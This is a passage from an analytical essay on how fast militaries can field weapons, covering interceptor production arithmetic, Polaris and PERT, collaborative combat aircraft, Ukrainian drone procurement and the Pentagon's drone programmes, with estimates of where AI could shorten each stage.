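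The Army's objective is 13,773 PAC-3 MSEs for 60 batteries, or about 230 for each. Suppose a new interceptor started production at the PAC-3 MSE's old rate of 600 a year, and output rose in a straight line to 2,000 over five years, then stayed there. The rate grows by g = 280 a year, so the total delivered after t years, up to the fifth, is

N(t) = 600t + ½·g·t² = 600t + 140t²

After five years the factory has delivered 6,500 missiles, and it adds 2,000 in each later year. The table shows how many months after production begins the military would reach different totals if it fired and sold none. The total of 4,300 roughly matches the backlog of foreign orders that FPRI reports.

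| Interceptors needed | Steady 600 a year | Rising to 2,000 over five years | Rising to 2,000 over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 (one battery's share) | 5 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1,700 (five weeks of war) | 34 | 23 | 18 |
| 4,300 (foreign backlog) | 86 | 46 | 34 |
| 13,773 (the Army's objective) | 275 | 104 | 91 |

The first battery has its missiles after four months and the sixtieth after more than eight years. Increasing output faster shortens the wait most for the middle totals. It takes only 13 months off the wait for the full 13,773, because by then the peak rate of 2,000 a year limits production. Exports would make the wait much longer. FPRI says 94% of the money in the April 2026 contract came from foreign sales. If half of the missiles went abroad, the Army would reach its objective after about fifteen and a half years.

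The illustrative 144-month programme allowed 36 months for production, enough for about 3,060 interceptors at the rising rate. Producing 13,773 would take 104 months and lengthen the programme to 212 months. Ten times faster design would then shorten it to 168 months, a speed-up of 1.26, compared with 1.43 for the original programme.

A ratio can hide an important advantage, because faster design still saves 43 months. A country with faster design could start production that much earlier than an otherwise equally capable rival. It would have almost 4,000 interceptors by the time the rival's factory started, even though neither country had shortened the production stage.

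A better design could also reduce the number of missiles needed. If an improved seeker or better targeting software let a battery fire one interceptor at each target instead of two, half the stock, about 6,890, would do the same job. The factory would reach that total after 62 months instead of 104. The reduction could be larger where crews now waste missiles. FPRI describes coalition batteries firing eight interceptors at a single Iranian drone, which shocked Ukrainian advisers. Some of the reduction needs only new software or different orders to crews, so it would apply to missiles already in storage.

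### Printed airframes and factories that switch products

The strongest reply to the production argument is that engineers can design a weapon to be easier to manufacture, with fewer parts, simpler joints and materials that several companies already make. The Pentagon is trying something like this with cheaper missiles. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) reports framework agreements, announced in May 2026, for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, which is about as many missiles as five years of PAC-3 MSE production at its planned peak.

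3D printing goes further, because a machine builds a structure in layers directly from a computer model, without the moulds and fixtures that a conventional factory makes for each new design. In 2011 engineers at the University of Southampton flew SULSA, a small uncrewed aircraft whose entire structure they had printed in nylon. The university said the method could take a custom aircraft from concept to first flight in days. That time is for a single unarmed research aircraft and does not include qualification or rate production.

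The T-7A is a better guide to full-sized military aircraft. It went quickly from design to first flight, but that period also left out qualification and rate production. The Air Force did not approve even low-rate production until nine years after the first flight.

Defence companies are now applying these methods to missiles. L3Harris (2026) announced an agreement in October 2026 to increase production of cheap munitions with Divergent, a company that uses software to design metal structures and then prints them. According to Denar, Lockheed and GM Defense, the military arm of General Motors, produced a first structural part for a weapon's body 22 days after signing their partnership. This is impressive for a new supplier, but it is one component, and the 22 days don't show how long the part will take to qualify or how many the factory can make each month.

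How much time such methods save depends on which part of the missile is late. In the PAC-3 MSE, the motor takes 30 months to arrive and seekers have limited annual output, so building the airframe instantly would not by itself deliver the missile any sooner. A cruise missile designer has more options because the missile can fly on a small jet engine, which needs no ammonium perchlorate. If the missile also uses a simpler seeker, a company might avoid both of the slowest parts, though it would then depend on the makers of small jet engines. An interceptor can't easily do without its rocket because it has to accelerate to several times the speed of sound within seconds. AI might be good at redesigning missiles to avoid slow parts if engineers gave it suppliers' lead times along with the performance requirements.

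Factories that can switch products would also reduce the output lost when designs change. Faster design tempts countries to replace each weapon as soon as a better one is ready, which can leave them with fewer weapons. Suppose the factory in the example changes to a new interceptor every two years, and each change sends output back to 600 a year. It would make 1,760 of each version, or 7,040 in eight years, compared with 12,500 if it had kept to a single design. The newer missiles would have to be nearly twice as useful on average to justify the changes, before counting the extra training and spare parts.

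A flexible factory would prevent most of that loss by switching designs without starting again at the bottom of the curve. Printers can already do this for a missile's structure, since they need only a new file and perhaps new settings. Motors are harder to change, because a new diameter needs new casting tools and a new propellant must be qualified. A company that used AI to update its missile every two years would therefore do best to keep the same motor for several versions and improve the software, the seeker's signal processing and the airframe.

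## Running stages in parallel: Polaris and the collaborative combat aircraft

Overlapping a programme's stages can save years even if no stage gets faster. The T-7A programme is doing this late in its life. In the 1950s, the US Navy did it from the start with Polaris, a nuclear missile launched from submerged submarines, and had the weapon at sea in less than four years. Its engineers had no AI and few computers, so any time they saved came from money, political priority and the way they arranged the work. The US Air Force is now taking a similar approach with its collaborative combat aircraft.

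### Polaris: 47 months from approval to patrol

In October 1956 a study group from the Navy, industry and universities concluded that a 30,000-pound missile could carry a suitable warhead 1,500 nautical miles, according to the encyclopaedia article *UGM-27 Polaris*. The Navy then dropped its earlier plan for a huge submarine that would carry four much larger missiles and surface to fire them. Polaris received funding and authorisation that December. On 15 November 1960 the submarine George Washington left Charleston, South Carolina, on patrol with 16 missiles. By Peter Lobner's count, that was 3 years and 11 months after approval.

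Sources differ on how far this beat the plan. Time's *The Watch Is Set*, a report from the period, gives 1963 as the original target. *The Polaris program*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, puts the patrol five years ahead of the original schedule, which would make the target 1965. If the target was 1963, the Navy finished in 47 months what it had expected to take between 73 and 84, a speed-up of roughly 1.6 to 1.8.

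The Navy saved time on the submarine by adapting one already under construction. Workers laid the keel in November 1957 for an attack submarine called Scorpion. During construction, the Navy renamed her George Washington and added a 130-foot missile section to the hull (Seattle Base, 2010). Four more submarines followed the same pattern. The Ethan Allen class, the first designed for missiles, did not go on patrol until June 1962, 19 months after George Washington. The conversion probably saved somewhat less than 19 months, because without it the shipyards would have started on the new class sooner.

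The Navy also accepted a less capable missile at first. The A-1 could fly about 1,200 nautical miles, a fifth less than the study group had proposed. Ignoring coastlines, the area of sea from which a submarine can reach a target grows with the square of the missile's range, so the shorter range shrank that area by about 36%. The A-2, which had the full 1,500-mile range, went to sea with the Ethan Allen. The first patrol came two to three years before the 1963 target, but if that target was for a missile with the full range, the Navy beat it by only 6 to 18 months, and much of the apparent saving came from fielding a less capable missile first.

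The rest of the work ran in parallel. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021) describes how engineers had to solve the problems of the submarine and the missile at the same time. When the missile's second stage ignited on the launch pad and flew off without the first in an October 1958 test, the submarine had already been under construction for 11 months. The Navy also planned the missile around a warhead that nobody had built, relying on the physicist Edward Teller's 1956 prediction that a sufficiently light one would be available by the early 1960s.

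Separate teams could work in parallel because they agreed early on how their parts would fit together. The A-1, A-2 and A-3 missiles all had the same diameter, and most of the submarines could carry later versions after modifications. Engineers could therefore keep improving the missile while shipyards built tubes for it.

The dates also allow a rough estimate of how much more time faster design could have saved. George Washington sailed on patrol 36 months after workers laid her keel. If engineers had finished every design on the day of approval, and construction and trials had still taken 36 months, the patrol would have come 11 months earlier, a further speed-up of 1.3. This estimate may be too low, since a shipyard with complete drawings might have worked faster.

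### PERT and its reputation

The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran Polaris under Rear Admiral William Raborn, had an estimated quarter of a million components to track, according to Booz Allen's *How PERT Transformed Project Management*. It turned for help to Booz Allen, a consulting firm, and Lockheed, which built the missile. The result was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners draw the project as a network of tasks, with arrows showing which tasks must wait for others. For each task, engineers give an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b. PERT turns these into an expected time and a spread:

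expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

spread = (b − a) / 6

Planners then add up the expected times along the critical path, add up the squares of the spreads, and use both totals to estimate the chance of finishing by a given date. Suppose engineers say that a missile's guidance will take 24 months at best, 48 at worst and most likely 30. The expected time is 32 months and the spread is 4. If the times follow a normal distribution, the chance of finishing within 36 months is about 84%.

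The basic PERT calculation can underestimate how long overlapping work takes because it follows only one path. Suppose a submarine needs four such systems, which separate teams build at the same time, each with an expected time of 32 months and a standard deviation of 4. Each system has an 84% chance of being ready within 36 months, but as in O-ring production the chances multiply, so the chance that all four are ready by then is only about 50%. The last system arrives after 36 months on average, compared with the 32 that PERT would give. Working in parallel is still far quicker than working in series, which would take 128 months. But an AI that speeds up only some of the parallel chains saves little time. If two of the four became so fast that they never held up the others, the average date for the last system would improve only from 36 months to a little over 34.

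The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky doubted that PERT did much for Polaris. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), he described it as a way to protect the programme from outside interference as much as a way to manage it. In a separate essay, he wrote that PERT "had nothing directly to do with the technical success" of Polaris, and that the Special Projects Office deliberately cultivated the myth that it did. Davies and Hobday, quoted in Laufer (2014), credit leadership, good management and shared commitment for the success, and say that the office used PERT mainly to impress visitors.

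The history of the programme supports Sapolsky. Managers could use a PERT network to see that the submarine was the slowest chain, but they had to look elsewhere for the ideas of cutting an attack submarine in half and accepting a shorter range, which changed the network. Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT* (2019) objects that the method assumes managers have already made all the decisions and leaves no room for learning. A standard PERT network also contains no loops, so it can't show engineers returning to design after a failed test.

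PERT may still have saved time in a way its inventors did not advertise, by persuading officials that the programme was under control. Those officials would then have had less reason to order reviews, and Polaris would have spent less time waiting for approval. Sapolsky's account makes this plausible but does not estimate the time saved.

### The W47 warhead

The Polaris warhead, the W47, turned out to be seriously defective. It failed a safety test in 1958, when engineers set off its explosive at a single point to imitate an accident and caused a nuclear explosion. Soon afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing until September 1961. The designers could not test a new core, so they added a mechanical safety device that had to come out when the weapon was armed. The submarine George Washington sailed before testing resumed.

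In storage, the device became brittle and could break or stick, leaving the warhead a dud. According to published histories, officials estimated in 1966 that about three-quarters of one version's stockpile would not work. The laboratory had to rebuild the warheads.

Testing missed the fault partly because the moratorium prevented any nuclear test of the modified warhead before it went to sea. The fault also developed with age, so a test of a new warhead would probably have succeeded anyway. In May 1962 the Ethan Allen fired a Polaris with a live W47 about 1,100 miles across the Pacific, and it exploded as intended. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* calls this the only complete test of an American strategic nuclear missile. But one success is weak evidence about a whole stockpile, since a single shot would have worked a quarter of the time even if three-quarters of the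 warheads had been duds that day.

Most American nuclear tests were for certifying new designs, so few checked weapons from the stockpile, according to the American Physical Society. The society also expects most ageing problems to appear in non-nuclear components, which engineers can test fully without an explosion. The W47's safety device was one of these components, so regular inspection could reveal its fault once the warheads were old enough to develop it.

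Overlapping the stages was only partly to blame. If the programme had waited for nuclear tests to resume, it could have tested a safer core and perhaps avoided the improvised device, but the first patrol would have come at least ten months later. The US government preferred a missile that might not work to no missile, which was defensible for a deterrent because the Soviet Union did not know about the fault either. An army that expects to fire its weapons has much less reason to accept that risk.

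### Airframes and software from different companies

The Air Force wants about 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), jets that fly themselves with limited direction from pilots in nearby fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril from five bidders to build and test prototypes. It buys their mission software in a separate competition, a policy that the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls "software sold separately".

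The division depends on a common interface. Broadly, each aircraft's own control software keeps it stable and carries out commands, while the mission software determines what the aircraft should do. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns, sets the rules for connecting the two. A software company can therefore write its program before the aircraft is finished, and an aircraft builder can change a wing without waiting for the software company.

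| Event | Date | Months after contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype contracts | April 2024 | 0 |
| Anduril announces its Ohio factory | January 2025 | 9 |
| First flight, General Atomics YFQ-42A | August 2025 | 16 |
| First flight, Anduril YFQ-44A | October 2025 | 18 |
| Other companies' mission software on both aircraft | February 2026 | 22 |
| Production contracts | 17 June 2026 | 26 |
| Anduril's first production aircraft and first live missile shot | July 2026 | 27 |
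| General Atomics' first live missile shot | November 2026 | 31 |
| Choice of main software supplier (planned) | Summer 2027 | about 39 |

The February integration put Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force called this proof that software could move between companies and aircraft. The integration shows only that the interface works on two aircraft with two programs. Moving one program from one aircraft to the other would be a better test.

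The Air Force can now buy mission software from a pool of six companies for six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. By summer 2027, the winner must have software good enough for initial operational capability. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to the people flying with it.

Running competitors in parallel lowers risk, while running necessary parts in parallel raises it. Suppose each software company has a 60% chance of being ready on time and each aircraft has an 80% chance. One company with one aircraft would succeed 48% of the time. If two companies each sold a sealed package of aircraft and software, the Air Force would get at least one success 73% of the time. With a common interface such as A-GRA, either company's software could fly on either aircraft, so the chance would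 rise to 81%. A third software company would raise it to 90%. The Air Force would have to pay several teams whose work it might not use. The calculation also assumes that the teams' failures are unrelated, but a mistake in A-GRA would affect all of them at once.

The production decision came 26 months after the first contracts, compared with 91 for the T-7A. Overlapping the stages explains some of the difference. Anduril says it refined its production system alongside the aircraft for two years and used its full-rate tooling on the prototypes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. But an uncrewed aircraft also needs no ejection system, which was the T-7A's most persistent problem.

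Both companies also had a head start that the 26 months don't include, much as the Navy had with Scorpion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, Anduril got its design in September 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, a small company that had already developed it. General Atomics' earlier XQ-67A served as a flying prototype for its aircraft, and the company had flown the MQ-20, its test bed for CCA technology, since 2008.

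Fielding also continues after the contracts are awarded. The Air Force plans to buy at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and in September 2026 it set a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). That would require adding about 350 aircraft in the three years after 2029. General Atomics has since brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing company, to help build fuselages.

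### What overlapping costs

Running stages in parallel means that somebody has to spend money before the results are in. Anduril announced its factory nine months before its aircraft flew. At the end of November 2026, General Atomics was still building aircraft with its own money while it waited for the government's funding plans to mature, according to its *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). Companies can afford this when they expect large orders, so steady demand matters as much here as it does in missile factories.

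The Air Force is also taking a risk. If the factories deliver the 150 aircraft evenly from July 2026 to the end of 2029, they will have finished about 43 by the time the Air Force chooses the software. At the Air Force's price ceiling of just under $30 million each, those aircraft would cost up to $1.3 billion and have no final program to fly their missions. The total will probably be smaller because production will start more slowly. The aircraft would keep most of their value if the software were late, but they would need refits if the chosen program required, for example, a more powerful computer.

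Separate teams also need an interface that stays the same. In the Polaris programme, the interface was largely a set of physical dimensions, which are easy to check. A software interface is harder to get right, because two programs can exchange valid messages and still interpret them differently. F-35 engineers met a similar problem with the models they joined in the Joint Simulation Environment. A-GRA makes it easier to join a program to an aircraft, but testers still have to fly the combination. Two aircraft and three programs make six combinations to test, and choosing one program cuts that to two.

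Some faults will appear late whatever managers do, so the programme must have room for rework. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. General Atomics paused flights of the type for about six weeks, resumed with a software fix, and received the production contract the following month. Engineers can easily copy a tested software fix to every aircraft, whereas a fault in a wing or a warhead means work on each one. Overlapping stages is therefore safest when the hardware is close to something engineers already understand and most of the uncertainty is in the software.

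### Predicting which designs will pass

In the illustrative 144-month programme, starting production at the same time as testing saves 36 months. If the tests reveal a fault, a refit adds r months. When the chance of a fault is q, the average saving is

36 − q × r

AI could make overlapping safer by reducing q. Suppose only 30% of candidate designs would pass testing without a major fault, and a refit takes 36 months. Starting production of a randomly chosen design early then saves about 11 months on average. Now suppose an AI predicts the test results, approving 80% of the designs that would pass and 20% of those that would fail. Out of every 100 designs, it approves 24 good ones and 14 bad ones, so an approved design has a 63% chance of passing. The average saving from overlapping rises to about 23 months, even though the tests take just as long.

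The prediction has to be reliable for the kind of weapon in question. An AI could learn from records of earlier tests, including the failures, but companies own many of those records and governments classify others. Like a simulator, it would do best with designs that resemble past ones. A predictor trained on tests of new warheads would have learned nothing about devices that become brittle in storage, like those in the W47.

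AI could also reduce the cost of late changes. When engineers alter one part, it could list the other parts the change affects, check both sides of an interface against the agreed rules and rerun every software test overnight. Using records of past delays, it could give planners more realistic estimates than engineers hoping to keep their funding, although programmes would have to use them even when they were unwelcome.

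Some steps still have to happen in sequence. Anduril's aircraft began flying with an inert missile in February 2026 and fired a live one at a digital target in July. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force describes General Atomics' tests as a "deliberate, phased test progression". Flights with an inert missile came first, to check how the aircraft handled and whether it carried out commands precisely. AI could shorten the analysis between flights, but testers would be reckless to fire a live missile before they had the results of those flights.

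Both aircraft are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Pilots can begin learning to work with the aircraft while the software companies are still competing, but they may have to relearn some of it after the Air Force chooses the software in summer 2027. Operational testers cannot judge the final combination of aircraft and software before then, however many aircraft the two factories have built.

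## Small drones: a cheaper product with shorter stages

A country can field a given weapon sooner by overlapping stages and simulating tests. It can also choose a weapon that needs less testing, less approval and simpler factories. Ukraine has done this since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, mainly with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Ukrainian engineers can change such a drone in weeks, the pace that Lavelle expects from AGI. This speed comes mostly from low prices, short rules and daily use in combat, and AI had little to do with it.

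### From a jammed drone to a modified one

For example, when Russian jammers cut the radio link between pilot and drone, the crew sees the drone miss or crash. One solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable instead. Another is terminal guidance, software that keeps the drone heading for the pilot's chosen target if the link breaks.

Ukrainian units can make small changes to their drones themselves. They used to need permission from the Command of the Logistics Forces to take a drone apart or rebuild it. Now a unit's own commander can approve this with one document, and another document covers all the drones the unit used up in a day, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*. Units may also buy motors, batteries and other standard parts directly, according to Censor.NET's *Government simplifies procurement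 rules for unmanned systems, EW equipment, and their components*.

Before the armed forces can buy and use a new model, it needs codification, an official listing. Under the reform that the ministry describes in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, the company approves its own technical specification and the state only registers it. For drones, the company's own quality certificate is enough, with no further state inspection. Officials also no longer have to confirm that the army needs a product before the ministry evaluates it.

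Testing and approving an unmanned system in Ukraine took one to two years on average before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI. That is 26 to 52 times faster, although it compares an average with a best case. In the illustrative 144-month programme, testing and approval were the stages that AI did not shorten. Ukraine shortened them by changing the rules and buying systems cheap enough to make the new rules tolerable.

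Front-line units do much of the testing. Too many untested products were reaching them without any legal procedure, so the government adopted a new procedure in April 2026. Under it, the defense ministry may buy new products quickly, and combat units try them and decide whether they work. *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, describes the change.

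Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said when he announced the reform that Ukraine had gone from seven drone manufacturers at the start of the invasion to more than 500. He was promoting his own reforms, and his count doesn't show how many of the 500 build drones in quantity. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, calculates that the industry lost over 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion and made over 4.6 billion in 2023, helped by grants, ministry orders and volunteer organisations. By July 2026 the ministry had codified 413 new unmanned aircraft systems that year, over 30% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian "Sokils," "Hydras" and "Kruks"* (2026).

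Output figures are harder to compare, because some count production, others capacity or deliveries. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the 2025 total was almost two and a half times the previous year's, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. In July 2026 President Zelensky put production of all drones at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*).

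Delivery figures roughly support him. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. By October 2026, its deliveries of all drones were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). If FPV deliveries grew at that rate all year, the agency would supply about 8.9 million in 2026. These figures all come from a government at war or from people serving it, but they agree well enough to show that output has grown several times over in two years.

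### Why testing is short, and what that costs

Cheap drones let testers use large samples. To measure a hit rate of about 30% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, testers would need about 320 flights, each of which uses up a drone. At $500 a drone, roughly what America's adversaries pay for a small one, the drones would cost $160,000. At $35,000, a typical price the Pentagon used to pay for a similar drone, they would cost about $11 million. With collaborative combat aircraft at nearly $30 million each, the same method would cost more than $9 billion, so nobody tests expensive aircraft this way.

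Drones also need no ejection seat, oxygen system or other crew protection. Drones used in combat face the enemy's real jammers and tactics, which F-35 testers could not find on any test range. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so 320 flights are less than 4% of one day's use. A soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about failures and that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

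Many drones still fail. In 2025, Ukraine counted 819,737 successful drone strikes confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is 27 strikes for every 100 FPV drones supplied, and the rate for FPV drones alone was probably lower because the count includes strikes by reusable bomber drones. The ratio depends on jamming, weather and pilots' skill as well as the quality of the drones, so it can't show how much short testing contributes to the failures.

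According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies figure cited by Steckler, drones reached their targets 10 to 20% of the time without AI-assisted navigation and 70 to 80% of the time with it, though the guided drones' strikes were still imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Taking the middle of each range, a $500 drone without the module costs about $3,300 for each arrival at a target, and an $800 drone with it costs about $1,070. It would take three million plain drones to reach 450,000 targets, but only 600,000 guided ones. Here AI reduces the number of drones that factories have to make, although each module needs a chip.

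Short tests also leave work for the units that receive the drones. Engineers spend hours fitting AI software to drones that workshops have built by hand, printed or mass-produced to different standards. Crews jam each other's frequencies and hit friendly drones. If an attack fails, the loss can be far greater than a $500 drone, because the soldiers who relied on it may be left exposed.

More autonomy may make testing longer again, because a drone that chooses its own targets has to tell friend from enemy and soldier from civilian, while one with a human pilot rarely attacks its own side. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, partly because people still outperform autonomous systems. Steckler thinks armies will tolerate less unreliability from autonomous systems because their failures do more harm. AI could therefore speed up drone design but make the drones harder to test.

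### Replicator's hundreds

The United States tried to buy drones in large numbers before it had cheap ones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems, in the air and at sea, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme, said thousands more were on contract and still in production, which would mean Replicator was late rather than a complete failure.

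Most of the drones Replicator delivered were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, the price of 200 drones at $500 each. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy explained much of the result. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and one office managed the Switchblade's aircraft while another managed its munition. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, some were too expensive or slow to build, and some were only concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many types of drone at once.

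Better AI might have helped with the software and the unfinished designs, but it would not have made a $100,000 munition cheap or led the military to choose a different one. The Switchblade had also struggled against Russian jamming, which Steckler attributes partly to limited early testing.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) puts the group's original budget for fiscal 2026 at $225.9 million, so the later $54 billion request was about 240 times larger. In July 2026 the Pentagon put the group under a single office for unmanned systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that by November the office had sent more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year. Over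 24,000 were for defence against drones and about 1,300 were attack drones.

LUCAS, one of those projects, shows how copying an existing weapon can save time. It is a one-way attack drone that a small company, SpektreWorks, reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces used the drone in combat about eight months later, around the beginning of March 2026. Its designers knew from the start that the concept worked because Iran and Russia had already proved it in war.

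### Drone Dominance and the missing motors

The Pentagon's larger effort, Drone Dominance, is closer to Ukraine's method. It began in December 2025 with about $1 billion for small attack drones and a plan for four contests roughly six months apart. Companies know the quantities and prices in advance, and the best performers get the largest orders. In the first contest, at Fort Benning in Georgia, about 100 service members spent 14 days flying drones from 25 invited companies. They scored each drone on realistic missions and said whether they would take it to war, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

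Production took much longer than testing. Eleven companies received orders for 22,320 drones and were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found from the programme's public tracker that they had delivered 13,440 by 25 August 2026, after more than five months. At that rate, the whole order would take about nine months. The trial would account for 5% of the time from its first day to the last delivery, so skipping it would make the round only 1.05 times faster.

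Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors made outside China. American law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, while Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones with them. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that only one company in the American market, in New Hampshire, makes drone motors. The Pentagon's goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 would take over 800,000 motors if every drone had four. The Pentagon can buy from allied countries, and it has offices that can lend to American suppliers. Officials knew about the shortage when they planned the contests and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build the missing factories.

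AI could help engineers redesign drones around whatever parts are available, but it can't make up for a missing motor. Guidance also increases the demand for chips. Steckler reports that the United States and its allies still lead in the advanced processors used for autonomy, while China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that handle flight control and communications. Even Ukraine still uses Chinese parts after years of working to replace them. A cheap drone has short stages partly because others have already built the factories for its components, and a war with China could close those factories to American buyers.

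The second contest took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, and the Pentagon announced the results in September 2026. All 11 drones in the long-distance trials flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first contest had flown 10, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The two contests did not have all the same contestants, but this is good evidence that repeated trials that lead to orders can improve a product quickly. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, including 14,000 from the California company Neros, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Neros was also the first to finish its order from the first contest.

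These quantities are small beside those in Ukraine, where 200,000 drones would last about 22 days. The American pace is slower too. Shaheen said that people she met in Ukraine described changing their drones every two weeks, though those changes are probably to software, radios and single parts rather than whole aircraft. At that rate, a Ukrainian company could make 19 rounds of changes during the nine months that the first American order may take, while the enemy also changed its jammers.

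The Army's next slow stage is training. By September it had fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026) reports that Colonel Gregory Merkl, who runs the Army's part of the programme, said the remaining work was training. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. The Army can train pilots while factories build drones, but only if it has practice drones and ranges where soldiers are allowed to jam and crash them.

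### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight barriers that slow the spread of AI through the American military. He mainly asks which of them a major war would remove. The table instead sorts them by whether AI could shorten the delay each one causes.

| Barrier | Steckler's example | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Recognising targets with a small onboard computer | Much of the work, if engineers have battlefield data |
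| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator's dependence on existing contracts | Drafting and checking documents, but not the decisions |
| Testing and evaluation | Six years of assessing the Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter | Planning and analysis, but few of the flights |
| Industrial challenges | Missing batteries, chips and rare earths | Redesign and scheduling, but not building the supply |
| Integration complexities | Pilot training and crowded frequencies | Part of it, by making drones easier to fly |
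| Cultural inertia | A decade of pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones | Very little |
| Political obstacles | Congress's refusal to let the Air Force retire the Global Hawk drone | Very little |
| Oversight constraints | Waits of up to an hour in Afghanistan for permission to fire | Little, unless commanders let machines decide |

Faster engineering does little to change military culture, as the Apache case shows. The Shadow drone paired with the helicopter took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache handled easily. Some units deployed without it, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025 because officers gained more by reporting success than failure. An AI could have accurately reported the Shadow's faults, but senior officers would still have had to accept the report.

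Steckler uses "oversight" mainly to mean the decisions people make during a mission, when the weapon is already in service, so it slows the use of drones more than their fielding. But somebody also has to write rules of engagement for autonomous weapons before units can use them widely, and that work could delay fielding to the first unit.

Money and engineers do not remove every barrier in government either. Pentagon officials can waive many rules, as the next section describes, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a waiver does not create trained testers. An engineer's security clearance takes most of a year. Certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so an AI tool that could shorten the paperwork may have to wait for its own approval.

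War and AI would mostly remove different barriers. Steckler expects political obstacles to fall early in a total war with an equal opponent, then bureaucratic ones, and then cultural ones once commanders see the consequences. AI would help most with technical problems and documents. Neither war nor AI would quickly supply motors, batteries and chips, or teach a large army to fight with drones. Steckler thinks the hardest industrial bottlenecks would remain even under wartime urgency, because a country needs years to learn to make the parts.

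Steckler's evidence comes largely from interviews and his own service. He chose drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. AI that runs only on computers, such as a tool for analysing intelligence, would avoid the motor shortage and much of the physical testing. His list of eight barriers is good, but he doesn't estimate how many months each one adds, so we can't tell from it which one lies on the critical path.

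### Submarines, interceptors and nuclear forces

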